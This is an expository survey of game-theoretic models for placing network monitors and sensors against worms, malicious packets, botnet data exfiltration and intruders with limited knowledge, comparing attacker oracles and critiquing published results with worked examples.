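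The attacker picks one host where the worm starts. At each step, every newly infected machine gets one chance to infect each of its neighbours, with a success probability that depends on the link. In a variant, infected machines keep trying. The attacker wins if the worm reaches his target before it reaches a monitor, or at the same moment. The defender's utility is the probability that she detects the worm before it reaches the target.

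An oracle can find the best attack by trying every starting host, but calculating what each attack is worth is difficult. Adding up the probabilities of every combination of successful and failed infections quickly becomes impractical, since 40 links already have about 10^12 combinations. The exact calculation is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem in NP, so there is probably no fast way to do it.

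The defender can instead simulate the worm many times and count how often she detects it. By the statistical bound that Haghtalab and colleagues use, about 18,400 simulations are enough to estimate one detection probability to within 1 percentage point with 95 percent confidence. The number doesn't depend on the size of the network, although each simulation takes longer on a large one. To be equally confident about 1,000 starting hosts at once, the oracle needs about 53,000 simulations for each host. It can then certify a defence only to within that margin and at that confidence level.

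### Why hiding the monitors makes the problem easier

The defender in this model uses a fixed set of monitors, which the attacker sees before choosing where to start. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best possible result.

The proof uses a network in which every infection succeeds. The worm takes one step to reach any monitor next to its starting host and two steps to reach the target. The defender therefore gets a utility of 1 if every possible starting host has a monitor next to it. Otherwise, the attacker starts at a host without one and the defender gets 0. An algorithm that guaranteed even 1 percent of the best result would have to find a way to cover every starting host whenever one exists, which is the NP-hard set-cover problem.

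With *n* possible starting hosts, the problem remains this hard even if the algorithm may use almost ln *n* times as many monitors as the best solution. When infections always succeed, a greedy method needs at most about ln *n* times as many. For example, if ten well-placed monitors could cover 1,000 starting hosts, the greedy method might use about 70.

*Towards Robust Monitoring of Stealthy Diffusion* (Tang, 2018) describes a game in which the defender plays a mixed strategy over monitor sets and the attacker doesn't see which set is drawn. The defender's oracle has to find a monitor set that does well on average against a given mixture of attacks, whereas a fixed defence has to do well against the worst attack.

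A network with two possible starting hosts shows the difference. Each host has a monitor position next to it, and a monitor there detects only attacks that start at that host.

| Number of monitors | Detection rate for the worse starting host | Average detection rate over both hosts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |

If protection is measured by the worse host, all the benefit comes from the second monitor, so a greedy method would calculate no gain from placing the first. The average rises by 1/2 with each monitor, so it does not have increasing returns. More generally, an average of quantities with diminishing returns also has diminishing returns, but their minimum may not.

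The greedy method's guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, therefore holds against any fixed mixture of attacks. Tang extends this guarantee to the whole game. Let *v* be the highest detection probability that any mixed strategy can guarantee. Against every mixture of attacks, some monitor set detects the worm with probability at least *v*, so the greedy method finds one that achieves at least 0.63*v*. The double-oracle method stops only when the greedy set is no better than the defender's current mixed strategy, so the final strategy also achieves at least 0.63*v* if the attacker oracle is exact.

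If a complete cover exists in the network from the hardness proof, the defender could therefore detect a worm from any starting host at least 63 percent of the time. The result for fixed monitors still holds, because an attacker who saw which monitor placement was drawn would start at an uncovered host.

As with the earlier guarantees, a strategy that meets this one can still allow large losses. If the best strategy lets 1 percent of attacks succeed, such a strategy could let 37 percent succeed.

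Fixed monitors did better in tests than the hardness result might suggest. Haghtalab and colleagues used random graphs with 100 nodes and a map of 68,526 separately run networks that make up the internet. For each test, they randomly picked a target, ten possible starting nodes and ten possible monitor positions. On the small graphs, a greedy method that aimed to improve the worst case came close to the best fixed set of monitors, although it can fail completely on other networks. A method with a guarantee did worse when limited to the same number of monitors. Because each test had only ten possible positions, there were at most 252 monitor sets of any given size, even on the internet map.

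### An attacker with 30 starting hosts

Tang gives the attacker more power by letting him start the malware on several hosts and change the infection probabilities of some links, for example by sending emails that encourage people to forward an infected file. The attacker wins if the outbreak would infect more than α machines without intervention and no monitor detects it before it has infected β machines. Setting β below α gives the defender time to react.

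Each link has an interval of possible infection probabilities, so the attacker appears to have infinitely many options. But the oracle needs to check only the two ends of each interval. If a link has infection probability γ and everything else stays the same, then

defender's utility = γ × (utility if the link transmits) + (1 − γ) × (utility if it doesn't).

This is a straight line in γ, so its lowest point is at one end of the interval. Suppose the attacker can choose any γ from 0.2 to 0.6, and the defender wins with probability 0.5 if the link transmits and 0.7 if it doesn't. She wins with probability 0.66 at γ = 0.2 and 0.58 at γ = 0.6, so he chooses 0.6. He would choose the lowest γ instead if the link mainly carried the infection towards monitors. If he can change several links, he can move each link's γ to one end of its interval in turn without making his attack worse. The same argument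 works against a mixed strategy, because an average of straight lines is also a straight line.

Tang proposes listing all combinations of starting hosts, links and interval ends. This is practical only if the attacker has very few of each. The test network, a snapshot of the file-sharing network Gnutella, has 8,114 hosts and 26,013 links. Even with one starting host and one altered link, there are about 422 million attacks, and the oracle has to estimate the value of each.

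The test allows 30 starting hosts and 50 altered links, which gives about 10^353 attacks by the paper's formula. Counting each combination only once still leaves about 10^256. No computer could list them, and Tang doesn't explain how the attacker oracle worked in this test.

Starting malware in more places can hurt the attacker. Haghtalab and colleagues give an example in which a worm always spreads to every neighbour. From one host, it reaches the target in five steps and the monitor in six, so the attacker wins. If the attacker adds a second host, four steps from the target and three from the monitor, the worm is detected first and the attacker loses. Adding a third host right next to the target makes the attacker win again. A greedy oracle that rejects harmful additions might miss combinations of hosts that work well together.

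Haghtalab and colleagues found that greedy attacks came within an average of 0.3 percent of the best possible attack on their small graphs, and within 3.1 percent on the internet map. But the attacker chose at most five of ten possible hosts, and the monitors were in fixed positions. The results are therefore little evidence of how well greedy attacks do when the attacker chooses 30 of 8,114 hosts against a mixed strategy.

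The Gnutella results therefore can't show how well the defence would perform against the strongest attack. The defender's expected utility rose as she got more monitors (from 60 to 100) and as α and β increased. All three changes make the game easier for her by definition, and the test didn't include a competing method. If the oracle missed strong attacks, the reported utilities are too high.

*Toward Robust Monitoring of Malicious Outbreaks* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the basic game so that the attacker chooses only the starting hosts, and treats varying link probabilities as an extension. An attacker choosing 30 starting hosts on the Gnutella network would still have almost 10^85 options.

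### Malicious packets from several entry points

In the packet-inspection game of Vaněk and colleagues, the attacker already controls several computers, which serve as his entry points. The network's routing rules fix the path from each entry point to each target, so he chooses only which target, if any, to attack from each entry point. With 200 entry points and 20 targets, he has about 10^260 possible attacks, even counting only those that use every entry point.

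If the defender inspects a fraction *x*(*i*) of the traffic *f*(*i*) at node *i*, the total delay is Σ *x*(*i*) × *f*(*i*), which must stay within her budget. She loses a target's value if at least one malicious packet reaches it. If two packets each get through with probability 0.9, the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The attacker gains the value she loses, minus a penalty for each packet she detects, because detection lets her block that packet's entry point.

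Vaněk and colleagues illustrate the game with two entry points, targets worth 2 and 6, a delay budget of 6 and a penalty of 1. Both entry points can reach the less valuable target through a node with traffic 5, but only one can reach the more valuable target, through a node with traffic 3. They report that the defender should inspect 68.6 percent of packets on the way to the less valuable target and 85.7 percent on the way to the more valuable one. The attacker then sends one packet to the more valuable target, with an expected utility of 0.001, and the defender loses 0.858.

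But the defender has a better strategy. If she changes the inspection rates to 68.4 and 86 percent, the delay is still 6.00, but the attacker's expected utility from the valuable target falls to 6 × 0.14 − 0.86 = −0.02. His other attacks also have negative expected utilities, so he would not attack, and she would lose nothing. The paper's solver sometimes returns local optima, which may explain the published figure.

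Their attacker oracle ignores the penalties and assigns entry points greedily. It picks the pair of entry point and target with the highest expected gain, then keeps adding the pair that raises the total most. Vaněk and colleagues state a theorem that this always finds the best attack, but there is a simple counterexample with two targets worth 1 each:

| Entry point | Chance of reaching target 1 | Chance of reaching target 2 |
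|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.80 | 0 |

The greedy oracle first sends A's packet to target 1. B can't reach target 2, so its packet also goes to target 1, which raises the total only to 0.98. Sending A's packet to target 2 and B's to target 1 gives 0.85 + 0.80 = 1.65. The proof replaces one pair in a supposedly better attack with the greedy pair, but it doesn't cover the case where the better attack already uses the same entry point for another target. Without penalties, the greedy attack is always worth at least half as much as the best one, so the oracle is a useful heuristic but can't certify a defence.

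Vaněk and colleagues use this oracle in a program called GRANDE. It starts with no inspection, finds an attack, and slightly raises the inspection rate at the node where doing so reduces damage most per unit of delay. It repeats this until the budget runs out. They say that GRANDE achieves at least 63 percent of the best result in the zero-sum game, but that guarantee applies to a fixed attack or a fixed mixture of attacks, while GRANDE responds to a different attack each time. The same worst-case problem arises for fixed malware monitors.

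The result can be much worse than 63 percent. Suppose a network has one entry point and ten equally valuable targets. Every route passes through a gateway, where full inspection takes 1.01 units of budget, and then through a separate node for each target, where full inspection takes 1 unit. With a budget of 1 unit, the defender can inspect 99 percent of packets at the gateway. GRANDE instead keeps choosing the separate nodes, which take slightly less budget, and ends with an inspection rate of 10 percent at each.

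In tests on scale-free networks, GRANDE was much faster than the exact formulations. With 100 intermediate nodes, the general-sum program took more than three minutes for three entry points and three targets. The zero-sum program took about 30 seconds for five entry points and four targets. GRANDE solved cases with 20 entry points and four targets in seconds. Its largest case, with 2,000 nodes, 200 entry points and 20 targets, took about 50 hours.

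The researchers measured GRANDE's accuracy on 50 networks with two entry points and two targets. When it adjusted inspection rates in steps of 1 percentage point, the defender's loss exceeded the loss under the reference solution by an average of less than 10 percent of the targets' total value. With steps of 0.1 points, the average was below 5 percent. With steps of 10 points, some solutions were almost optimal and others were useless. An attacker with two entry points has few ways to combine them, so this test can't measure how much the greedy oracle misses when there are 200 entry points.

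### Stolen data on its way out

A botnet is a group of computers that an attacker has secretly taken over. Nguyen, Wellman and Singh (2017), in *A Stackelberg Game Model for Botnet Traffic Exfiltration*, study an attacker who uses a botnet to copy valuable traffic and send it to a server outside the network. The attacker chooses which computers to compromise, up to a limit. For each place where he copies data, he also chooses a chain of compromised computers to relay it to the server. The data follow the network's normal routes between consecutive computers in the chain.

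In their example, hosts 0 and 1 exchange data through machine 4, while hosts 2 and 3 exchange data through machines 5 and 8. The attacker compromises machines 4, 5 and 7. Machine 4 sends its copy of the data through machine 8 to machine 7, and machine 5 sends its copy through machine 6 to machine 7. Machine 7 then forwards both copies through machine 9 to the attacker's server. A detector on machine 8 stops the copy from machine 4, while a detector on machine 9 stops both.

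Each pair of hosts has a value, which the attacker gains and the defender loses if at least one copy of the pair's traffic gets past the detectors. To find an attack's expected utility, the defender adds up the values of the pairs whose traffic gets past each set of detectors, then averages the totals, weighting each by the probability of using that set.

The ORANI algorithm uses a mixed-integer linear program as its attacker oracle. The program has yes-or-no variables for which computers to compromise and whether each copy escapes each detector set. Other variables describe the relay chains, and constraints make every chain lead from a machine whose data is copied to the attacker's server through compromised computers.

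The oracle's task is NP-hard. The *Online Appendix* (2017) to *A Stackelberg Game Model for Botnet Data Exfiltration* (Nguyen, Wellman and Singh, 2017) proves this by showing that the game includes the problem of driving past road checkpoints as a special case. If the attacker steals from one machine, can compromise any number of computers, and faces no detector on the machine with the data, then choosing a relay chain is equivalent to choosing a road route.

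ORANI also has a greedy attacker oracle, which adds one compromised computer at a time. Comparing the options at each step still requires finding the best relay chains, which is NP-hard, although the program for this is smaller. The greedy oracle can also miss attacks that need several compromised computers at once. For example, if the normal route out of a valuable machine always has a detector, compromising only that machine or only a relay gains nothing, but compromising both might let all the data out.

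Nguyen and colleagues tested ORANI on parts of ten internet providers' networks. They drew 50 samples of 24 nodes from each network and compared ORANI with three simpler strategies. One, called Uniform, spreads the detectors evenly at random. The other two, CWP and ECWP, favour nodes that are central to the network. The table gives the defender's expected loss for four of the providers and the average for all ten:

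| Network | ORANI, exact oracles | ORANI, greedy oracles | CWP | ECWP | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Verio | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Telstra | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 1.08 |
| VSNL | 0.86 | 0.90 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| Average of all ten | 0.67 | 0.73 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 1.00 |

On average, the exact version reduced the loss by about a third compared with Uniform, but the reduction ranged from 16 percent for VSNL to 59 percent for AT&T. Favouring central nodes was slightly worse on average than placing detectors evenly at random. An attacker who knows the defender prefers central nodes can relay data around them.

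The greedy version lost only slightly more than the exact one. On randomly generated networks, Nguyen and colleagues improved it by assuming the attacker was stronger than he was. When he could compromise 20 percent of the computers, the defender did better by preparing for 40 percent. A greedy oracle underestimates the attacker, and assuming a larger botnet partly makes up for this.

These experiments used small networks because the running time of the exact version grows exponentially. A sample of 24 nodes leaves out most of the routes an attacker could use in a provider's full network.

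The later work adds a second algorithm, ORABI, for an attacker who broadcasts. Every compromised computer that receives stolen data passes them on to all the others, so the attacker chooses only which computers to compromise. The data escape if at least one chain of compromised computers avoids the detectors.

Broadcasting can help the attacker considerably. Suppose he has two separate relay routes and the defender places her only detector on one of them, chosen by coin toss. If he sends the data over one route, it escapes half the time. If he sends it over both, it always escapes, because he needs only one clear route.

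This advantage depends on the assumption that a detector blocks only the copy that passes it. In the malware models, one contact with a monitor defeats the attack, so spreading widely is risky for the attacker. Broadcasting would be risky too if a security team investigated the first blocked copy and shut down the botnet. An operator choosing between these models therefore needs to know how quickly her staff can act on an alarm.

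The attacker oracle problem remains NP-hard when the attacker broadcasts. The proof in the *Online Appendix* adds a hub that always has a detector and arranges the routing so that data pass through the hub unless the attacker has compromised a computer in every layer of the network. The limit on how many computers he can compromise allows exactly one per layer, so he again has to choose a single chain.

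### The attacker oracles compared

| Attack | Model | Attacker oracle | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connected group of people | Wang and colleagues | Local search, then a mixed-integer program | NP-hard, even without a bonus for links |
| Malware from one starting host | Haghtalab and colleagues | Try every host and simulate the spread | Few attacks to check, but exact utilities are #P-hard |
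| Malware from several hosts, with altered links | Tang | List all combinations, using only the ends of each interval | Polynomial number of attacks for fixed limits; NP-hard if the number of starting hosts is unlimited |
| Packets from several entry points | Vaněk and colleagues | Greedy assignment of targets to entry points | Polynomial time, but can miss the best attack |
| Stolen data, one path from each source | Nguyen and colleagues | Mixed-integer program, or greedy choice of computers | NP-hard; the greedy version still has to solve an NP-hard routing problem |
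| Stolen data, broadcast | Nguyen and colleagues | Mixed-integer program, or a greedy heuristic | NP-hard |

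## Attackers who know less or choose differently than the model assumes

The attacker oracles described so far take the defender's exact mixed strategy as input, but a real attacker has to estimate it from what he sees. He may also have goals the defender hasn't considered, or choose badly. In a zero-sum game, none of this can raise her expected loss above the level she planned for, as long as he can't see the outcome of her random draw. Her expected loss can be several times that level if the game is general-sum.

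### Noise and the value of moving first

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest noise in what the follower sees can eliminate the advantage of moving first. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example. In terms of two competing firms, the payoffs (leader's first) are:

| | Follower yields | Follower competes |
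|---|---|---|
| Leader is aggressive | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader is moderate | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's action, it yields to an aggressive leader and competes with a moderate one, so the leader chooses to be aggressive and gets a payoff of 5. If the firms move simultaneously, the leader chooses to be moderate because that is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower therefore competes, and the leader gets only 4.

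Suppose the follower receives a report of the leader's action that is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain that the leader will be aggressive, it dismisses any report of moderation as an error and yields anyway. But then the leader could get 6 by switching to moderation. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one from simultaneous play, in which the leader gets 4.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. If the leader is aggressive 99 percent of the time, a report of moderation is equally likely to be true or false, so the follower is indifferent between yielding and competing. If the follower yields after about 49 percent of such reports, the leader is indifferent too. The leader's average payoff is then 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. As the noise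 shrinks, this equilibrium approaches the Stackelberg outcome.

*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) tested the two predictions on students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. With 1 percent noise, the number of leaders who chose the aggressive action rose from 13 out of 20 in the first round to 19 in the fifth. With 10 percent noise, it rose from 7 to 14, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 out of 11 to 9. Followers mostly trusted the reports, and leaders learned to exploit this. The results favour van Damme and Hurkens's prediction, at least for experienced players with two options each.

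A small cost of observing the leader's action can have the same effect as noise, because a follower who is sure what the leader will do has no reason to pay to check. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games this cost reduces the leader's payoff to what it would be if the action were unobservable. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) finds a mixed equilibrium that preserves the value of commitment when the follower can pay for a more precise signal.

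Bagwell's leader wants the follower to see one particular action, whereas a defender who places monitors at random wants the attacker to know the probability of each placement but not which placement was drawn. The attacker can learn these probabilities only by watching many draws, so noise mainly takes the form of errors in his estimates.

### Estimating the probabilities from a few draws

In the earlier general-sum game with two hosts, the defender watches host 1 with probability 0.66. A fully informed attacker slightly prefers host 1, and the defender loses 0.34. If the attacker thinks the probability is above 2/3, he attacks host 2 instead, and the defender loses 2.64.

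Suppose the attacker watches 20 draws and takes the observed frequency as the true probability. With probability 0.45, he sees the monitor on host 1 at least 14 times and therefore attacks host 2. The defender's expected loss is 1.38, four times what she planned for and more than the loss of 1 from always watching host 2. Even after 5,000 draws, errors in his estimate would lead him to attack host 2 about 16 percent of the time.

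She can protect herself by staying further from the tie. If she watches host 1 half of the time, the same attacker chooses host 2 with probability 0.06, and her expected loss is 0.59. *Risk-Averse Strategies for Security Games with Execution and Observational Uncertainty* introduces RECON, an algorithm that builds in such margins to allow for errors in the attacker's observations and mistakes by staff who carry out the schedule.

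In zero-sum games, the defender has much less reason to change her strategy. Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2018), in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, compare the usual strategy, which assumes a fully informed attacker, with the best strategy against one who sees exactly *k* draws. They scale utilities to lie between −1 and 1. If the defender has *m* monitors that each cover at most *d* targets, their proof shows that the usual strategy gives up at most

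2 × √(ln(*mdk* + 1)/*k*) + 2/(*mdk* + 1).

With five monitors that each cover one host, the bound is 0.07 for 10,000 draws but 0.50, a quarter of the whole range, for 100 draws. It is therefore reassuring only if the attacker is very patient or sees many draws a day.

It is also weaker when one monitor covers many hosts, as is common in networks. Blum and colleagues prove that the gap can then be large. To apply their construction to an attacker who sees three draws, suppose a sensor can cover any ten of 1,000 hosts, and 20 of the hosts are very slightly more valuable than the rest. The usual strategy covers each host about 1 percent of the time. The defender could instead use six sets of ten hosts from the valuable 20, chosen so that each of the 20 belongs to three sets and any three sets leave at least one of the 20 uncovered. The attacker then always finds one of the 20 that he has not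 seen covered, attacks it, and is detected half of the time. But if he knew her probabilities, he would attack one of the other 980 hosts and never be detected.

In *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, An, Kempe and colleagues model an attacker who starts with a belief about the defender's mixed strategy and updates it after each draw he observes. More observations don't always help him. With one monitor and two targets worth 1 and 0.99, the defender's smallest expected loss is 0.497 if the attacker sees one draw and 0.470 if he sees two. After one draw, the attacker always thinks one target is better protected than the other. After two, he may have seen each target covered once, in which case he attacks the more valuable one. The defender can anticipate this and cover that target more.

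They also simulated 100 random general-sum games with five targets, one monitor and payoffs between −100 and 100. The table shows how much utility the defender lost by misjudging the number of draws the attacker had seen:

| Draws he saw | She assumed 1 | She assumed 5 | She assumed 10 | She assumed full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 11.6 | 21.3 | 49.3 |
| 5 | 23.4 | 0 | 8.2 | 35.9 |
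| 10 | 41.0 | 21.7 | 0 | 26.2 |

A rough guess usually beat the standard Stackelberg strategy, and overestimating the attacker hurt the defender less than underestimating him. But the gains depend heavily on the attacker's initial belief, which the defender is assumed to know. In this test, he starts convinced that she covers all five targets equally. Even if he sees the monitor on the same target five times in a row, his estimate of how often she covers it rises only from 20 to 27 percent. The advantage was smaller when he started from a belief based on an equilibrium strategy.

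In *Security games with surveillance cost and optimal timing of attack execution*, An, Brown and colleagues treat surveillance as a cost to the attacker, who may therefore act on partial knowledge. *Solving stackelberg games with uncertain observability* considers a defender who doesn't know whether the attacker can observe her strategy. Its algorithm alternates between a Nash equilibrium solver and a Stackelberg equilibrium solver.

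### Intruders who see the sensors, guess, or hold beliefs

Kouam and Rass (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, compare three levels of attacker knowledge in one model. An intruder already inside a network moves along an attack graph, whose links represent exploits that take him from one compromised state to the next. The defender returns at random times to redeploy her sensors, and he moves between her visits. In the paper's tests, he takes an average of two steps between visits, so the probability that he completes at least *n* steps before she returns is (2/3)^*n*. A sensor always detects him if he reaches its node.

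The defender uses a fixed placement, computed differently for each kind of intruder:

- If he sees the sensors, a mixed-integer program finds the placement that minimises his chance of success on his best remaining route.
- If he knows nothing, he treats every placement as equally likely and plans his route accordingly. The defender tests each possible placement against that route.
- If he has some information, the defender samples many beliefs he might hold and computes his route for each. She then picks the placement with the lowest average chance of success. Kouam and Rass suggest that she could also plant misleading traces to influence his beliefs.

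Suppose an intruder can reach a target in two steps through one node or in three steps through two others, and the defender has one sensor. Without the sensor, he would succeed with probability 0.44 on the short route and 0.30 on the long one. The sensor belongs on the short route at both extremes of what the intruder might know about it. An intruder who sees it takes the long route and succeeds with probability 0.30, while one who knows nothing about it takes the short route and always fails.

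Kouam and Rass's model leaves out the central case in security games, in which the attacker knows the probability of each sensor placement but not which placement was drawn. They exclude randomisation because they consider it hard to put into practice, so in what they call the Stackelberg case the attacker already knows where the sensor is. If the defender instead put the sensor on the short route 60 percent of the time and on the long route otherwise, the attacker would succeed with probability 0.18 on either route.

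The tests used attack graphs of two industrial robots and of Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable demonstration network. On the graph of the MiR100, a transport robot, all three methods chose the same placements because most routes pass through a few nodes. With five sensors, the intruder succeeded 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when the defender guarded the shortest paths.

Unguard has four largely separate lines of attack, so the best sensor placement depended on what the intruder knew. The optimised placements reduced the intruder's chance of success from about 37.5 percent with one sensor to 9 percent with five, while guarding the shortest paths with five sensors left it at 27.5 percent. Finding the bottlenecks in a network that clearly has them may therefore matter more than knowing what the attacker knows. These percentages assume perfect sensors and an intruder who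 reasons exactly as modelled.

### When part of the draw leaks

An insider or a hacker may tell the attacker where some of the monitors are today. *Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Terrorist Plot Detection Games* (2017) adds such leaks to the problem of watching a network of suspects and computes the agency's strategy with a double-oracle method.

If a leak occurs with probability *λ*, regardless of the draw, the defender's expected loss in a zero-sum game is

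The defender's expected loss is (1 − *λ*) × (loss from the attacker's best attack without a leak) + *λ* × (average loss from his best attack after each possible leak), where *λ* is the probability of a leak.

After a leak, the attacker considers only the monitor sets consistent with what he has learned. A linear program can still find the best mixed strategy, but it needs a separate set of constraints for each possible leak.

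If monitor positions can leak, the defender's best strategy may be to mix more monitor sets while keeping the same marginal coverage. Take the earlier example of two monitors and four hosts, each now worth 1, and suppose the position of one monitor leaks 30 percent of the time. If the defender monitors either A and B or C and D, with equal probability, her expected loss is 0.65. If she uses all six pairs equally, it is 0.55, because the attacker learns less about the other monitor from the leaked position.

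She may also have to give up randomising. Suppose she has one monitor to cover a database server worth 3 and a print server worth 1, and the monitor's position sometimes leaks to the attacker. If it leaks less than a third of the time, she should still watch the database server with probability 3/4. If it leaks more often, she should always watch the database server and accept a loss of 1. A defender who doubts that she can keep the monitor's position secret therefore needs to estimate how often it leaks before she decides to randomise.

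An attacker can learn some information without an insider. In *Adversarial patrolling games* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012), the attacker sees the defender's current position and uses it to predict her next moves. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) considers defenders whose actions are only partly observable. For instance, an attacker might see that a sensor is installed but not whether it is switched on.

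### Attackers with unknown goals

The defender may not know what the attacker wants. In a Bayesian Stackelberg game, she considers several attacker types, each with his own payoffs and probability. Each type best-responds to her mixed strategy, and she chooses the strategy that maximises her average utility over the types. *Playing Games for Security* (Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues, 2008) gives an exact algorithm for such games. Tambe and colleagues report that the Los Angeles airport schedules use several types with different capabilities and preferences.

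Suppose that in the general-sum game with two hosts, host 2 is worth 1 to one type of attacker and 1.5 to another. The first type switches to host 2 when the defender watches host 1 more than 2/3 of the time, and the second when she watches it more than 4/7 of the time. If she chooses 2/3, she loses 1/3 against the first type but 8/3 against the second. If she chooses 4/7, both attack host 1 and she loses 3/7. Choosing 4/7 is better when the probability of the second type is above about 4 percent.

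Having several attacker types makes the game harder to solve because each type may respond differently. With five attacks and ten types, there are almost 10 million combinations of responses, and the simplest method solves a linear program for each combination. *Approximation Methods for Infinite Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Kiekintveld, Marecki and Tambe, 2011) develops approximations for payoffs that vary continuously, which would otherwise require infinitely many types.

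A defender who faces the same attacker repeatedly can learn from his choices instead. *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, by Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala, studies this problem. Each time she commits to a mixed strategy, she sees which attack is his best response to it. With two hosts, she can start at *p* = 1/2 and raise *p* if he attacks host 1 or lower it if he attacks host 2, halving the interval each time. Ten responses locate the value of *p* at which he switches hosts to within 0.001.

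With *N* monitor sets, the boundary between two attacks depends on *N* − 1 unknown numbers. The defender can determine them by finding *N* − 1 points on the boundary with the same halving method. For 20 monitor sets, this takes about 190 attacker responses for one pair of attacks, and more if the attacker sometimes responds with an attack outside the pair.

Each response is a real attack, so this approach suits frequent, minor intrusions better than rare disasters. It also assumes the attacker always chooses his best attack for the day. If he knows the defender is learning, he can attack host 2 early to persuade her to leave host 1 unwatched.

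### Attackers who sometimes choose badly

Quantal response is a model of imperfect choice. The attacker chooses better attacks more often, but not always. His probability of choosing attack *A* against the mixed strategy *x* is

*P*(*A*) = exp(*λ* × *V*(*x*, *A*)) / Σ exp(*λ* × *V*(*x*, *A*′)),

where *V* is his expected utility, the sum runs over all attacks, and *λ* now measures how sensitive he is to differences in utility. At *λ* = 0 he chooses completely at random, and as *λ* grows he approaches a perfect best response.

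When the defender watches host 1 with probability 0.66, the two hosts are worth 0.68 and 0.66 to the attacker. With *λ* = 5, he chooses host 2 about 48 percent of the time, and the defender's expected loss is 1.43 instead of 0.34. Against this attacker, she does best to watch host 1 about 46 percent of the time, which reduces the loss to 0.60. *λ* has to be estimated from data on real choices, and it depends on the units of the payoffs.

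PROTECT, the program for Coast Guard patrols in Boston, models attackers with quantal response instead of assuming they are perfectly rational. Quantal response is harder to apply to network attacks because its formula sums over every possible attack, so an oracle that returns only the best route is not enough to predict the attacker's behavior.

Pita and Tambe (2010) tested defences in 2,960 games played by 218 people, under four conditions that differed in how well the players could observe the defender. The best defence was robust to attackers who settle for a slightly inferior attack, and it also accounted for anchoring, the tendency to start from the belief that all options are equally likely and adjust too little after seeing evidence. It earned significantly higher rewards than the alternatives and was at least as fast to compute.

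Anchoring can help a defender who predicts it correctly. Suppose the attacker's estimate is halfway between equal coverage and the truth. The defender could then watch host 1 up to 5/6 of the time before he switched to host 2, and her loss would be only 1/6. But if he knew the true coverage, she would lose 10/3. The experiments support preparing for human error, but volunteers who play short games for small stakes may behave differently from someone who has spent months inside a network.

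### What survives when the attacker model is wrong

In a zero-sum game, the defender's Stackelberg strategy is also a minimax strategy, so her expected loss is at most some amount *v* against every attack. This limit holds even if the attacker chooses out of ignorance, error or habit, because the defender's expected loss is then an average of expected losses that are all at most *v*.

A general-sum Stackelberg strategy may accept a large loss from one attack because the model predicts that the attacker will choose another. The table compares three strategies in the game with two hosts:

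| Probability of watching host 1 | Loss, perfect best response | Loss, 20 observed draws | Loss, quantal response with *λ* = 5 | Loss, worst attack for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.38 | 1.43 | 2.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 2.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The last row is the strategy described earlier for a defender who knows nothing about what the attacker values. The middle row is better if the attacker is at least roughly rational.

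Even the zero-sum guarantee fails if the attacker learns the outcome of the defender's random draw. The guarantee also depends on calculating *v* with accurate figures for the defender's loss from each attack and the reliability of her sensors, and with a correct list of possible attacks.

### Evidence from the field

Most of the field evidence concerns patrols and checkpoints. Tambe and colleagues describe a comparison of PROTECT's schedules with schedules made by people, and an assessment by a team of mock attackers. Los Angeles tested another program, TRUSTS, for ticket inspections on its metro, where fare evasion cost an estimated $5.6 million a year. The sheriff's department patrolled on the program's schedules and measured the revenue recovered. Riders decide every day whether to pay, and inspectors can count those who don't, so fare evasion provides far more data than terrorism does.

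In another overview from the same period, Tambe and colleagues list packet inspection in computer networks as a future application. The network studies described in earlier sections, and the 2026 tests by Kouam and Rass, often use maps of real systems, but their attackers are algorithms or simulated processes. These studies show how well a strategy performs if attackers behave as the model assumes, but not how real intruders respond when an operator starts to randomise.

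A field trial would have to account for attacks that nobody notices. If an operator records more intrusions after randomising her sensors, she may be detecting a larger share of them or facing more. If she records fewer, she may have deterred intruders or be missing more of them. Mock attackers make the comparison easier, because the operator knows how many attacks they made and can count the ones her sensors missed.
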